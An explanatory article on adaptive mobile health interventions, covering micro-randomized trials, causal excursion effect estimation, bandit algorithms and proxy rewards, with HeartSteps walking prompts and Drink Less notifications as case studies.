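# What adaptive mobile health interventions teach about proxy rewards for user wellbeing

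## How adaptive health apps decide, and how trials test them

Adaptive mobile health interventions are phone and wearable systems that try to help people change everyday behaviors, such as walking more, drinking less, brushing twice a day or choosing food with less salt. They work mostly by sending prompts (notifications, texts or suggestions), and they use current data about the person, such as location or recent steps, to decide when to send a prompt and what it should say. Researchers call such a system a just-in-time adaptive intervention, or JITAI. A scoping review, *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, found 62 of them, for behaviors from exercise to gambling. Most of that work (71%) aimed to find out whether the system was feasible, acceptable or usable, a much earlier stage of research than testing whether it improves health.

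The first JITAIs followed rules that experts wrote in advance. Many newer ones use an algorithm that learns to adjust the prompts to increase a numerical reward, such as the steps walked in the next half hour or whether the user opened the app. The designers want better health over years, but they can't measure that soon enough to guide each prompt, so the reward has to be a proxy. Any AI system meant to improve a person's wellbeing has this problem. Mobile health is a useful place to study it because researchers have run randomized trials that measure effects on the proxy, on the behavior behind it and, less often, on health itself.

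### The parts of a JITAI

The standard teaching example of an adaptive health app is HeartSteps, a phone app with a wristband tracker that encourages sedentary adults to walk. In *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) use it to define the vocabulary.

A *decision point* is a moment when the system chooses whether to send a prompt, and which one. HeartSteps has five a day, at times each participant picks: around the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. The team had first planned a decision point for every waking minute, but earlier data showed that step counts vary most around those five times, which suggested that prompts had the most potential to change activity then.

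At each decision point the system has a set of *options*. In HeartSteps these are a suggestion to walk for two to five minutes, a suggestion to get up and move for a minute or two, and no prompt. *Tailoring variables* are the facts that the choice may depend on, such as the person's current location, the weather, or how long they have been in the program. A *decision rule* uses these variables to select an option, for example "If the person is at home or at work, suggest a walk; otherwise send nothing."

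The *distal outcome* is the long-term result the intervention is meant to produce, here lasting physical activity and, through it, a healthier heart. The *proximal outcome* is what researchers measure soon after a decision point, here the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The 30-minute window was a compromise, because fifteen minutes might not give someone time to act on a suggestion, while over an hour the effect of a two-minute stretch would be too small to detect among the steps people take for other reasons.

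In HeartSteps, the proximal outcome is a small part of the distal one, since both are step counts. Often the two outcomes measure different things. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes a smoking study, MARS, whose distal outcome is seven consecutive days of abstinence by week 12. Its proximal outcome is whether the person used a self-regulation strategy in the past hour. Linking the two requires a theory about how people quit, which could be wrong.

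Prompts take the user's time, attention and patience, which researchers call burden, and people respond less to a stimulus they meet often, which is called habituation. Qian and colleagues therefore advise designers to send the fewest prompts that achieve the intended effect. To find that minimum, designers need to know when a prompt works.

### The micro-randomized trial

An ordinary randomized controlled trial assigns each person once, to the app or to a comparison, and compares the groups at the end. That can show whether the whole package worked. It says little about whether the lunchtime prompt helped, or whether it helped only on dry days. The micro-randomized trial (MRT), which Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed in *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015), answers the smaller question by randomizing the same person again at every decision point. In HeartSteps it went like this:

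1. At a decision point, the phone checks whether the person is *available*. Someone who is driving, already walking or has switched notifications off gets no prompt, and no randomization happens.
2. If the person is available, the system makes a random draw: a 30% chance of a walking suggestion, 30% of a brief-movement suggestion, 40% of nothing.
3. The wristband counts steps for the next 30 minutes.
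4. The same thing happens at the next decision point, five times a day for 42 days.

That makes 210 decision points per person. With 37 participants, available about 80% of the time, the trial produced roughly 6,000 small experiments.

Klasnja and colleagues chose the odds in step 2 with the burden on users in mind. They had planned a 40% chance of a prompt, for an average of two a day. In pilot testing, people missed about one prompt a day because they had left their phone in a bag or coat pocket. The researchers raised the chance to 60%, so that the app would send an average of three prompts a day and people would see about two.

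The design's main advantage is that it needs few participants. Each person contributes both prompted and unprompted moments, so much of the comparison is within the same person over time, and stable differences between people, such as having an active or a sedentary job, largely do not affect it. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a tenth of a standard deviation, even if people were available only half the time.

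An MRT estimates the effect of a prompt only at moments when people are available, and that set of moments can change during the trial. People drop out of the comparison when they mute the app because it annoys them, or when it works so well that they are already walking at the decision point. The average effect in week six may therefore describe a different mix of people and moments from the average in week one.

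### The causal excursion effect

The quantity an MRT is built to estimate is the *causal excursion effect*. In words, it is the average difference that sending a prompt at one decision point makes to the proximal outcome, when everything before that point followed the trial's own random schedule. The "excursion" is the brief departure from the schedule: at this one point the prompt definitely goes out, or definitely does not. In symbols,

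$$\beta(t,s)=E\big[\,Y_{t+1}^{\text{prompt}}-Y_{t+1}^{\text{none}}\;\big|\;I_t=1,\;S_t=s\,\big].$$

Here $Y_{t+1}$ is the proximal outcome after decision point $t$, and the superscript marks whether a prompt is sent at $t$. Both terms have the same earlier prompts, as delivered by the schedule, and the expectation $E$ averages over them. $I_t=1$ restricts the effect to available moments. $S_t$ is any context the analyst wants to examine separately, such as location or day in the study, and can be left empty for an overall average. Only one of the two outcomes happens at a given moment, so nobody can compute the difference for one person at one time. Randomization makes the prompted and unprompted moments comparable, so analysts can still estimate the average difference.

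Because the formula averages over earlier prompts, the effect depends on the schedule as much as on the prompt. Qian and colleagues compare one prompt every other day with four prompts a day. Even if the wording were identical, the trial with four prompts a day could find an effect near zero because its participants had stopped paying attention.

### Why a simple comparison can mislead

HeartSteps had a fixed 60% chance of sending a prompt, so an analyst can compare prompted with unprompted moments fairly directly. This comparison becomes harder when an algorithm favors some moments over others, because the chance of a prompt then depends on context.

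Take an invented app that prompts more often in quiet hours, when the user is sitting down, than in busy ones:

| | Available decision points | Chance of a prompt | Average steps without a prompt | Average steps with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 100 | 80% | 100 | 160 |
| Busy hours | 100 | 20% | 500 | 520 |

Suppose a prompt raises a user's step count from 100 to 160 in quiet hours and from 500 to 520 in busy ones. Half the decision points are quiet, so the average effect is a gain of 40 steps. If 80 of 100 prompts go out in quiet hours and 20 in busy ones, the prompted moments average (80 × 160 + 20 × 520) / 100 = 232 steps. The 100 unprompted moments are 20 quiet and 80 busy, and they average (20 × 100 + 80 × 500) / 100 = 420. Comparing these two averages makes each prompt appear to reduce walking by 188 steps, because most prompts went out when people were sitting still.

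Weighting corrects this by giving each moment a weight equal to a chosen reference probability divided by the actual probability of what happened. With a reference of 50%, a prompted quiet moment counts for 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and an unprompted quiet moment for 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. In busy hours the two weights swap. Each of the four groups now has a total weight of 50, as if the app had prompted with 50% probability every time. The prompted average becomes (160 + 520) / 2 = 340 and the unprompted average (100 + 500) / 2 = 300, which gives the correct difference of 40.

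An analyst could instead skip the weights and put "quiet or busy" into an ordinary regression. In this example that also gives 40, but only because 80% and 20% are equally far from 50%. If the busy-hour chance were 10%, the weighted answer would still be 40, but the regression would give about 46, because it gives more weight to contexts where the split between prompt and no prompt is more even.

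The usual method for real trials is the *weighted and centered least squares* estimator, from Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*. It picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimize the sum, over all available moments, of

$$W_t\,\big[\,Y_{t+1}-g(H_t)^{\top}\alpha-(A_t-\tilde p_t)\,S_t^{\top}\beta\,\big]^2,\qquad W_t=\frac{\tilde p_t(A_t)}{p_t(A_t)}.$$

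$A_t$ is 1 for a prompt and 0 for none, $p_t$ is the actual randomization probability, and $\tilde p_t$ is the reference probability. The term $g(H_t)^{\top}\alpha$ is a rough prediction, based on the person's history $H_t$, of how many steps to expect anyway. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of interest. The context $S_t$ here includes a constant, so if it includes nothing else, $\beta$ is the average effect.

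The weights do what they did in the example. Centering, which means subtracting $\tilde p_t$ from $A_t$, keeps a bad guess about the baseline from biasing $\beta$. After weighting, the centered term averages $\tilde p_t(1-\tilde p_t)+(1-\tilde p_t)(0-\tilde p_t)=0$ whatever the person's history, so any error in the baseline guess is multiplied by something that averages zero. This protection matters because the history holds hundreds of variables by the last HeartSteps decision point, and nobody has a correct model of how they jointly predict walking. A better guess still makes the estimate less noisy. The randomization has already removed confounding, and Boruvka and colleagues state explicitly that centering does not serve that purpose.

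The standard regression was also tested in simulated trials of 30 people with 30 decision points each, where a context variable changed both the chance of treatment and the size of its effect. The true average effect was −0.20. As the context variable's influence grew, the regression's estimate moved from −0.17 to −0.10, and in the worst case its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 78% of the time. The weighted and centered estimate stayed at −0.20, and its intervals contained the true effect at close to the intended 95% rate.

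### How the algorithms learn

Designers can use an MRT to help choose a decision rule that then stays the same, or they can let an algorithm revise the rule while people use the app. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, report that most deployed health systems of the second kind are *contextual bandits* with fairly short-term rewards. A contextual bandit is a learning algorithm that picks the action with the best expected immediate reward in the current situation and ignores later effects. The name comes from the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who must divide plays between trying machines out (exploration) and playing the best one so far (exploitation).

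*Thompson sampling* is the most common way to strike that balance in digital health trials, according to *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025). The algorithm keeps a probability distribution for how well each option works, rather than a single best estimate. At each decision point, it draws one random value from each option's distribution and chooses the option with the highest value. It then updates the distributions as new data arrive.

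Suppose the algorithm currently estimates that a prompt adds 10 steps in this context, with a standard deviation of 20. About 69% of draws are above zero, so it sends a prompt 69% of the time. If more data leave the estimate at 10 but shrink the standard deviation to 5, it sends a prompt 98% of the time. The algorithm therefore explores less as its estimate becomes more certain, without anyone having to schedule the change.

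Trial designers usually keep some randomness in the algorithm's choices. In the system that Liu and colleagues built for a planned trial called ADAPT, the chance of a prompt stays between 10% and 90%. These limits prevent extreme weights in the analysis. If the algorithm sends a prompt in some context only 1% of the time, then with a reference probability of 50%, a single prompted moment in that context counts as 50, and one unusual afternoon can change the overall result.

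The bandit's main weakness is that its objective counts only the immediate reward and ignores how a prompt affects later rewards. Suppose a prompt adds 60 steps if the user got no prompt at the previous decision point, but only 20 if they did. Because 20 steps is better than none, the bandit sends a prompt every time, and after the first one it gains 20 steps per decision point. Prompting at every other decision point would gain an average of 30, with half the interruptions. Adding recent prompts to the bandit's context variables does not help. It would correctly learn that a prompt adds 60 steps after a pause and 20 otherwise, but would still choose 20 steps over none.

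*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in the second version of HeartSteps, partly because the first trial had shown the response to suggestions fading over time. The algorithm keeps a running "dosage" score. At each decision point the score shrinks by 5%, then goes up by one if the user has had a prompt since the previous decision point, so a single prompt's contribution halves in a little under three days. The algorithm uses this score to estimate the future harm of one more prompt, and the sampled benefit has to exceed that harm. If the harm term is set to zero, the method becomes a bandit again, and the benefit only has to exceed zero.

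A more complete solution would plan over weeks or months, but this is hard to do with the available data. Delayed effects are weak, and each user provides only a few decisions a day. An algorithm that estimates long chains of consequences learns slowly from such noisy data, while its users lose interest. ADAPT, which Liu and colleagues scheduled to begin in fall 2026, goes further in this direction than most. Its reward is a weekly survey score of how people feel about being active, so each score covers twelve decisions, and its model allows for burden that appears only a week later.

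### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The reward in these systems is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the desired outcome, and better planning doesn't change that. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that proxies tend to fail when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." App openings may track healthy eating well enough while nobody is trying to increase them, but an algorithm that maximizes openings will favor whatever prompts get the app opened, whether or not people eat better. A proxy can also become less accurate without anyone gaming it. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that a person who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app, so the reward falls even though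 the intervention succeeded. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the wider field, treats whether an algorithm can raise such rewards and whether they affect lasting health as separate questions.

### What a micro-randomized trial cannot show

An MRT estimates the short-term effects of single prompts. This is also true of newer uses of the design. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) analyzes immediate outcomes and describes this as the most common practice. A clear gain in the proximal outcome can still fail to improve the distal one. Qian and colleagues list some reasons: the gain may be too small to matter, the theory linking the two outcomes may be wrong, or the person may compensate. For example, someone may take the suggested walk at lunch and skip the usual one after dinner, which a 30-minute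 step count would record as a success.

*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) estimates how a single prompt affects an outcome at the end of the study, rather than in the next half hour. Applied to HeartSteps, which had 37 participants, the method found no detectable average effect on daily steps in the final week. The confidence interval ran from 107 fewer steps to 245 more, a range that includes both a worthwhile benefit and a modest harm.

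Even a precise estimate of the excursion effect would not measure the effect of the whole program. Suppose, in one of the models Qian uses to represent burden, that each prompt adds 60 points to a final health score, each back-to-back pair of prompts subtracts 60, and prompts go out at random half the time. Forcing one extra prompt at a typical moment gains 60 points but loses, on average, 30 through the prompt before it and 30 through the prompt after it, so the excursion effect is zero. Yet compared with sending nothing, the program adds 15 points per decision point (half of 60, minus a quarter of 60), so it would be a mistake to read the zero as "the app does nothing" and scrap the program. The excursion effect is zero because no other constant rate of random prompting does better in this model.

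It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from positive proximal effects that people are better off with the app than without it. Every participant in an MRT like HeartSteps has the app, so the trial cannot show how they would have done without it. To find that out, Qian and colleagues recommend an ordinary randomized controlled trial comparing the finished program with a suitable control.

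## HeartSteps: walking suggestions and a fading response

In the first HeartSteps trial, prompts raised step counts sharply in the first days and hardly at all a month later. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports that the six-week trial enrolled 44 sedentary adults, and *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that 37 of them completed it. The trial compared sending no prompt with sending either a walking suggestion or an "anti-sedentary" suggestion to get up and move briefly.

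### A 14% average that began at 66%

Over the whole trial, a prompt of either kind raised the 30-minute step count by an average of 14%, or 35 steps on top of an average of 253. That is about 20 seconds of walking. Qian and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1% to a gain of 31%, so this average alone is not quite enough to show that the prompts worked. Walking suggestions added 24% (59 steps), while anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect.

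The initial effects were much larger: 66% (167 steps) for a prompt of either kind, and 107% (271 steps) for a walking suggestion. To describe the decline, Qian and colleagues fit a straight line to the effect of a prompt on the logarithm of the step count:

$$\text{effect on day } d = 0.507-0.018\,d,\qquad d=0 \text{ on the first day.}$$

On the first day this gives $e^{0.507}-1$, the 66% gain. The gain falls to 16% by the middle of the trial ($d=20$) and to zero around day 29. On the last day ($d=41$) the line gives −0.231, which would mean that a prompt reduced walking by 21%. That figure shouldn't be taken literally. A straight line falls at a constant rate, so one fitted to a response that dropped to zero and stayed there would also end below zero.

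The average of this line over the 42 days is about 0.14, close to the overall result. A steady daily gain of 14% would have the same average, but it might justify sending prompts for years, whereas this fading one suggests stopping or changing them after three or four weeks. The average also depends on when the trial ends. If the team had stopped after two weeks, the same line would have given an average gain of 48%.

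In *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, Yu and Qian (2024) used flexible curves to analyze the same trial minute by minute. People began to respond about 10 minutes after a prompt, and the effect was gone by about 40 minutes. Prompts worked better on weekdays, and when the person had taken fewer than 56 steps in the previous half hour. Even in these favorable conditions, the prompts worked mostly in the first ten days or so.

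The minute-by-minute curves also show anti-sedentary suggestions starting out stronger than walking suggestions and then fading faster, which Yu and Qian read as rapid habituation. But in their 30-minute totals, the initial gain is 107% for walking suggestions and only about 27% for anti-sedentary ones, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The mismatch probably comes from taking the logarithm of each minute's steps, which gives a lot of weight to minutes that go from no movement to a little. So it is unclear whether people got used to the anti-sedentary suggestions or never responded much to them.

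The effect of messages also faded in a six-week micro-randomized trial of 93 students who used an activity app called DIAMANTE. The researchers sent motivational and feedback texts and tracked daily steps with the phone's pedometer. Sending any text initially added 729 steps a day, but this gain shrank over time. The messages, users and outcome all differed from those in HeartSteps, so the decline is unlikely to be specific to HeartSteps' suggestions.

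### Why the response might fade

At least five explanations fit a shrinking effect, and each leaves different traces in the data.

| Explanation | What changes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People notice prompts less after seeing many of them | The response falls faster when prompts are more frequent, and comes back after a pause or with new messages |
| Novelty wearing off | Early enthusiasm for a new app disappears | The response falls with days since the start, however many prompts people get, and a pause does not restore it |
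| Burden | People notice the prompts but find them annoying | People read prompts and dismiss them, mute the app more often and rate it worse |
| Ceiling | People already walk as much as they can at those times | Step counts without a prompt are high, and the most active people respond least |
| Habit | People now walk without prompting | Step counts without a prompt rise, and stay up after the prompts stop |

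The right response depends on why the effect shrinks. Sending fewer prompts should help with habituation and burden, but would do little about lost novelty. If people have formed a habit, the app has succeeded and can stop prompting them. A system that measures only the effect of each prompt cannot distinguish that success from failure, because the effect shrinks in both cases.

A ceiling effect is unlikely in HeartSteps, because an average of 253 steps in half an hour is only about two and a half minutes of walking.

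There is also some evidence that people did not form a walking habit. If they had learned to walk unprompted, step counts at unprompted moments should have risen. Qian and colleagues' model has a general time trend of −0.011 per day, which mixes prompted and unprompted moments. Because the model centers the prompt indicator at 0.6, the trend for unprompted moments alone is −0.011 + 0.6 × 0.018, which is almost exactly zero. On these numbers, the effect disappeared because people walked less after prompts, while their walking without prompts stayed flat.

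This is only suggestive. Qian and colleagues advise against interpreting such baseline coefficients unless the baseline model is correct, and nobody can be sure that it is here. The model also adjusts for steps in the half hour before each decision point, and the app sent nothing to people who were already walking. The result would therefore barely reflect someone who had started taking walks just before the usual prompt.

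Separating habituation from lost novelty is harder. In the same data, Liao and colleagues found that prompts had less effect on people who had recently received more of them, and that these people also tended to take fewer steps later. This favors habituation or burden, since enthusiasm for a new app should fade regardless of the number of prompts. But everyone starts the trial with no recent prompts, so recent exposure rises with time in the study for the first week or so. A cleaner test would randomize people to periods with many or few prompts, or stop the prompts for two weeks and then restart them.

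To separate habituation from burden, researchers need to know whether people saw the prompt. *Temporal Dynamics of Treatment Receipt in a Text Message Intervention* describes a study in which ten participants received five texts a day for 16 weeks and replied to each one as soon as they had read it. Such replies help researchers distinguish people who no longer notice messages from those who read them and stay seated. But replying is also a burden, and the study paid participants $15 for each week in which they answered at least 75% of the texts, so they may have been more attentive than ordinary users would be.

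### How later algorithms represent fading

The second version of HeartSteps responds to fading with the dosage score described earlier. In symbols,

$$X_{t+1}=0.95\,X_t+\mathbf{1}[\text{prompt since decision point } t].$$

The score levels off at around 12 with three prompts a day and around 4 with one. After a week without prompts, a score of 12 falls to 2. Liao and colleagues chose the 5% decay rate after trying several on data from the first trial. Dosage significantly influenced the effect of prompts only when the score decayed fairly slowly.

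Each night, the algorithm solves a simplified planning problem in which a prompt affects the future only by raising the dosage score. It uses the solution to estimate how much one more prompt would reduce future reward at each dosage level. The next day, it compares that reduction with the prompt's immediate benefit.

Suppose the algorithm estimates the benefit at 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the future harm at 0.10. The benefit exceeds the harm in 69% of random draws, so the algorithm sends the prompt with that probability. A bandit, which ignores future harm, would send it with 93% probability, which the HeartSteps limits of 10% and 80% would reduce to 80%. If the estimated future harm were 0.25, the algorithm's probability of sending the prompt would drop to 16%.

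At a constant rate of prompting, the dosage score gets most of the way to its final level in about nine days. It can therefore represent an early drop in the response, but not a decline that continues into the fifth week like the one in the straight-line fit. The dosage score is easier to reconcile with Yu and Qian's finding that prompts worked mostly in the first ten days.

Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, give every option a hidden state of its own, which the algorithm estimates from each person's responses. In the linear version of their model, the state $x$ and the expected reward are

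$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+B\,\pi_t+K,\qquad E[r_t]=C\,x_t+D\,\theta.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is 1 if the algorithm picks the option at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. $A$ is the share of the current state that carries over, $B$ is the change from using the option once, and the constant $K$ sets the resting level. $\theta$ is the option's lasting effect, and $C$ and $D$ convert the state and the lasting effect into reward. The HeartSteps dosage score follows the same update equation with $A=0.95$, $B=1$ and $K=0$.

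This example illustrates habituation and recovery with the invented values $A=0.8$, $B=-10$, $K=0$, $C=1$ and $D\theta=60$, where the reward is the number of steps gained over sending nothing. The app sends five prompts in a row, pauses for five decision points, and then sends another prompt.

| Decision point | Prompt | State $x$ | Steps gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | Yes | −10 | 50 |
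| 3 | Yes | −18 | 42 |
| 4 | Yes | −24.4 | 35.6 |
| 5 | Yes | −29.5 | 30.5 |
| 6 to 10 | No | rises from −33.6 to −13.8 | 0 |
| 11 | Yes | −11.0 | 49 |

By the fifth prompt the gain has halved, and the pause restores most of it. If the app never paused, the state would settle at −50 and each prompt would add only 10 steps. Prompting at every second decision point would eventually add about 38 steps per prompt. That averages 19 steps per decision point, nearly twice the gain with half as many prompts.

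Li and colleagues' method would still prompt every time in this example because, like the bandit, it considers only the immediate reward. To skip some prompts, it would have to subtract the later reward lost by prompting now, as Liao and colleagues' algorithm does. Li and colleagues' method makes more sense when the app has several kinds of message, because the algorithm can switch to one it hasn't used recently while the others regain their effect.

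Li and colleagues tested their method on data from two micro-randomized trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder. The method came closer than existing algorithms to the reward of an ideal policy that is given every parameter in advance. Like the HeartSteps team, they set a minimum probability for each option.

Both models assume that a person's response recovers when prompts stop. If the response faded because the novelty wore off, it would not recover, and the algorithm would hold back prompts for no benefit. The first HeartSteps trial offers little evidence on whether responses recover. Given its odds of prompting and about 80% availability, a full day without a prompt would occur by chance only about once in 25 days, and a week without one almost never.

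### What a 30-minute step count misses

The trial's outcome and the second version's reward both cover only half an hour, so neither can show whether people walked less later in the day to make up for a prompted walk. With 80% availability, the app sent about 2.4 prompts a day. An average gain of 35 steps per prompt comes to 84 steps a day, which is small enough that skipping one short errand on foot would cancel it.

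Yu and Qian's longer windows give a first check on whether people walk less after a prompted walk. In their analysis, a walking suggestion raised the step count by 22% over 30 minutes, 25% over 40 minutes and 14% over an hour, though the one-hour figure is not distinguishable from zero. An hour contains roughly twice as many ordinary steps as half an hour, so a 22% gain would shrink to about 11% even if nobody cut back. The 14% estimate therefore gives no sign that people cut back within the hour, but it is too imprecise to rule that out. It also doesn't cover later changes, such as skipping a walk after dinner.

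The student trial measured daily step totals, so its early gain of 729 steps cannot simply be walking moved from the evening to the afternoon. The HeartSteps team could check for such a shift by counting steps from each prompt until bedtime, but a few dozen extra steps are hard to detect against ordinary variation over a whole day, so the trial would need many more participants.

Using the logarithm of the step count as a reward gives too much weight to the first few steps. Qian and colleagues add 0.5 to each step count before taking the logarithm, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. On that scale, going from 0 to 10 steps adds about 3.0, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds only 0.7. The transformation is reasonable in a trial analysis because it makes skewed data easier to analyze. But the second version of HeartSteps also uses the logarithm of the step count as its reward,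 and an algorithm that maximizes it gains more reward by getting someone to walk across the room than by doubling the length of a real walk.

Zeros are also the least reliable part of the data. The wristband in the first trial recorded only positive counts, so a zero could mean that the person was sitting still or not wearing the band. Yu and Qian replaced zeros with step counts from participants' phones where they could, and their main conclusions did not change.

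### Longer trials and a different reward

HeartSteps II, a year-long trial, could show much more about fading. In *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues (2022) describe a study of 96 sedentary, overweight adults who wear a tracker for a baseline week before they get the app. Researchers can compare walking in that week with walking on later unprompted days, which would help to detect a habit. The team also now sends anti-sedentary suggestions only when the tracker has counted fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes, instead of at fixed times. This fits Yu and Qian's finding that people respond better after sitting still.

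The trial is complete, according to its registry entry, the University of Southern California's *Developing Dynamic Theories for Behavior Change*. One analysis, *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, uses data from ten participants, each with less than 40% of key measurements missing. People who keep wearing a tracker and answering surveys for a year probably tire of the app least. Their data may help explain how engagement and walking influence each other, but cannot show how the average participant's response changed over the year.

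For the third version, the HeartSteps team is replacing the reward. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* that recent evidence ties lasting physical activity more closely to how people feel about being active than to short bouts of activity. The new suggestions therefore pair walking with something pleasant. ADAPT, the planned trial with the weekly survey reward, will test this approach for three months in 60 people who are finishing or have recently finished cardiac rehabilitation, according to TrialX's registry listing, *adapt micro randomized trial*.

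A survey score has two advantages over a 30-minute step count. Moving a walk from the evening to lunchtime does not raise the score, and a person who no longer needs prompts can still score well. But pleasant messages might improve people's answers without getting them to walk more. ADAPT's participants will also wear a Fitbit, so the team can check whether step counts rise along with the scores.

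## Drink Less: notifications that open the app but do not keep users

HeartSteps counts the behavior it tries to change, but an app for cutting down on alcohol can't count drinks unless people report them. Developers therefore often measure use of the app instead. Researchers designed Drink Less, a free iPhone app, for UK adults who drink heavily and want to drink less. Users can set goals, plan for difficult situations and keep a diary of what they drink. The standard version sends everyone the same notification at 11 AM: "Please complete your mood and drinks diary."

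Researchers use the word "engagement" for several things. The protocol for the Drink Less notification trial, *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2020), separates experiential engagement (attention, interest and feeling) from behavioral engagement, which usage logs can measure. The logs give frequency (number of sessions), amount (time per session), depth (how much of the app people use) and duration (how many days they use it). *Understanding Health Behavior Technology Engagement* (Cole-Lewis, Ezeanochie and Turgiss, 2019) instead distinguishes "Big E" engagement with the healthy behavior from "little e" engagement with the app. A notification could easily increase frequency without increasing duration, or increase "little e" engagement without increasing "Big E" engagement.

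The obvious problem for Drink Less was that people stopped using it. *Engagement With a Behavior Change App for Alcohol Reduction* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 19,233 users and found that half had disengaged by day 22, meaning they then went at least seven days in a row without opening the app. People were about four times as likely to open it in the hour after the 11 AM notification as in the hour before. But people may be freer at 11 than at 10, so the team needed a randomized trial to measure the notification's effect.

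### A 3.5-fold effect in the first hour

*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of new Drink Less users recruited between January and April 2020. All scored at least 8 out of 40 on the AUDIT questionnaire, where 8 or more indicates excessive drinking. At 8 PM each day for 30 days, the trial randomly assigned 350 of them to receive no message (40% chance), the standard diary reminder (30%) or one of 30 new messages (30%), such as "Setting a doable goal can help you drink less." In two parallel groups, 98 users got no notifications and 121 got the standard reminder daily at 11 AM.

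| | No message | Standard message | New message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the app within an hour | 3.6% | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Opened the app within 24 hours | 28.0% | 34.2% | 35.1% |

A message made people 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour (95% CI 2.91 to 4.25), or nine more openings per 100 messages. People did not open the app in the hour after about 87 of every 100 messages. The new messages did about as well as the old one.

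Over 24 hours the ratio drops to 1.26 (95% CI 1.19 to 1.34). Much of this drop reflects a higher baseline, because far more people open the app at some point in a day than in any given hour. But the absolute gain also shrinks, from nine per 100 messages to just under seven. So in about a quarter of the cases where a message got someone to open the app within the hour, they would have opened it later anyway.

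It is less clear whether the effect faded. Bell and colleagues estimated a ratio of 3.85 on the first day, falling by 0.7% a day, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.5% a day to a rise of 1.2%. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the trial in *Incorporating nonparametric methods for estimating causal excursion effects in mobile health*, using the number of screens people viewed between 8 and 9 PM. On average a message tripled that number, and the effect fell from about 4.4-fold at download to about twofold after 30 days. This decline was statistically significant with their new methods, but not with the older method Bell and colleagues had used.

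Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to habituation, but it could also be lost novelty, as with HeartSteps. One test is whether a message works less well when the user also got one the evening before. *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2025) reports almost no difference in the same data, but the confidence interval includes a reduction of about a third.

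### Dropout under three notification policies

| Policy | Users analyzed | Median days to disengagement | Disengaged by day 23 | Median sessions in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard message daily at 11 AM | 120 | 11 | 69% | 10.5 |
| Random messages at 8 PM | 349 | 11 | 66% | 9 |
| No notifications | 97 | 7 | 73% | 6 |

Time to disengagement did not differ significantly between the three policies (P = .42). This is only weak evidence that notifications make no difference, because the trial was much smaller than planned. The team wanted 2,000 users and reported randomizing 598, although the three groups add up to 569. About 40% of users did not consent, downloads in March 2020 were lower than forecast, and the team could not extend the trial because another one was starting.

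The plan called for 400 users in each of the two parallel groups, enough to detect a 10-point difference in disengagement. The observed difference was 4 points in favor of the daily notification, with a rough 95% interval from 8 points in favor of no notifications to 16 points in favor of the daily one. A 10-point benefit therefore remains possible. The micro-randomized group also fell far short of its target of 1,200, which is why the original analysis provided so little evidence about fading.

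Even so, there is reason to expect little lasting benefit from a 3.5-fold momentary effect. A user with a 60% chance of a message each evening gets about 18 messages in 30 days. If each message adds just under 0.07 days with any app use, the total is about 1.2 extra days that month.

The ratio can also stay the same while users leave. Suppose 100 people have the app, and 14 of them would open it after a message but only 4 without one. If half delete the app and the rest open it at the same rates as before, those numbers fall to 7 and 2. The ratio is still 3.5, but a message now produces 5 extra openings instead of 10.

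### What "opened the app" records

The trial's primary outcome was whether a user opened any screen of the app between 8 and 9 PM. Even a glance at the dashboard counted, though swiping the notification away did not. Bell and colleagues set no minimum amount of use because the dashboard shows people information about their drinking and gives access to the app's tools, so anyone who opens it could benefit. Sessions were short, with a median of 35 seconds in the micro-randomized group and 43 seconds in the group without notifications. Both figures are underestimates because the log does not record how long people look at the last screen. In the earlier records, sessions became much shorter after the 11 AM notification.

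The outcome does not measure whether people filled in the diary, which the standard message asks them to do. The protocol lists a diary entry within the hour as a secondary outcome, but the 2023 paper leaves that question for later work. Someone who reads the message and drinks less but does not open the app counts as a failure.

The trial also does not show whether anyone drank less. Bell and colleagues judged the diary entries too noisy to measure this, because many were missing and users often filled in several days at once. The reminder may also affect which days people record. In the earlier data, users logged more alcohol-free days than drinks in the hour after the 11 AM notification.

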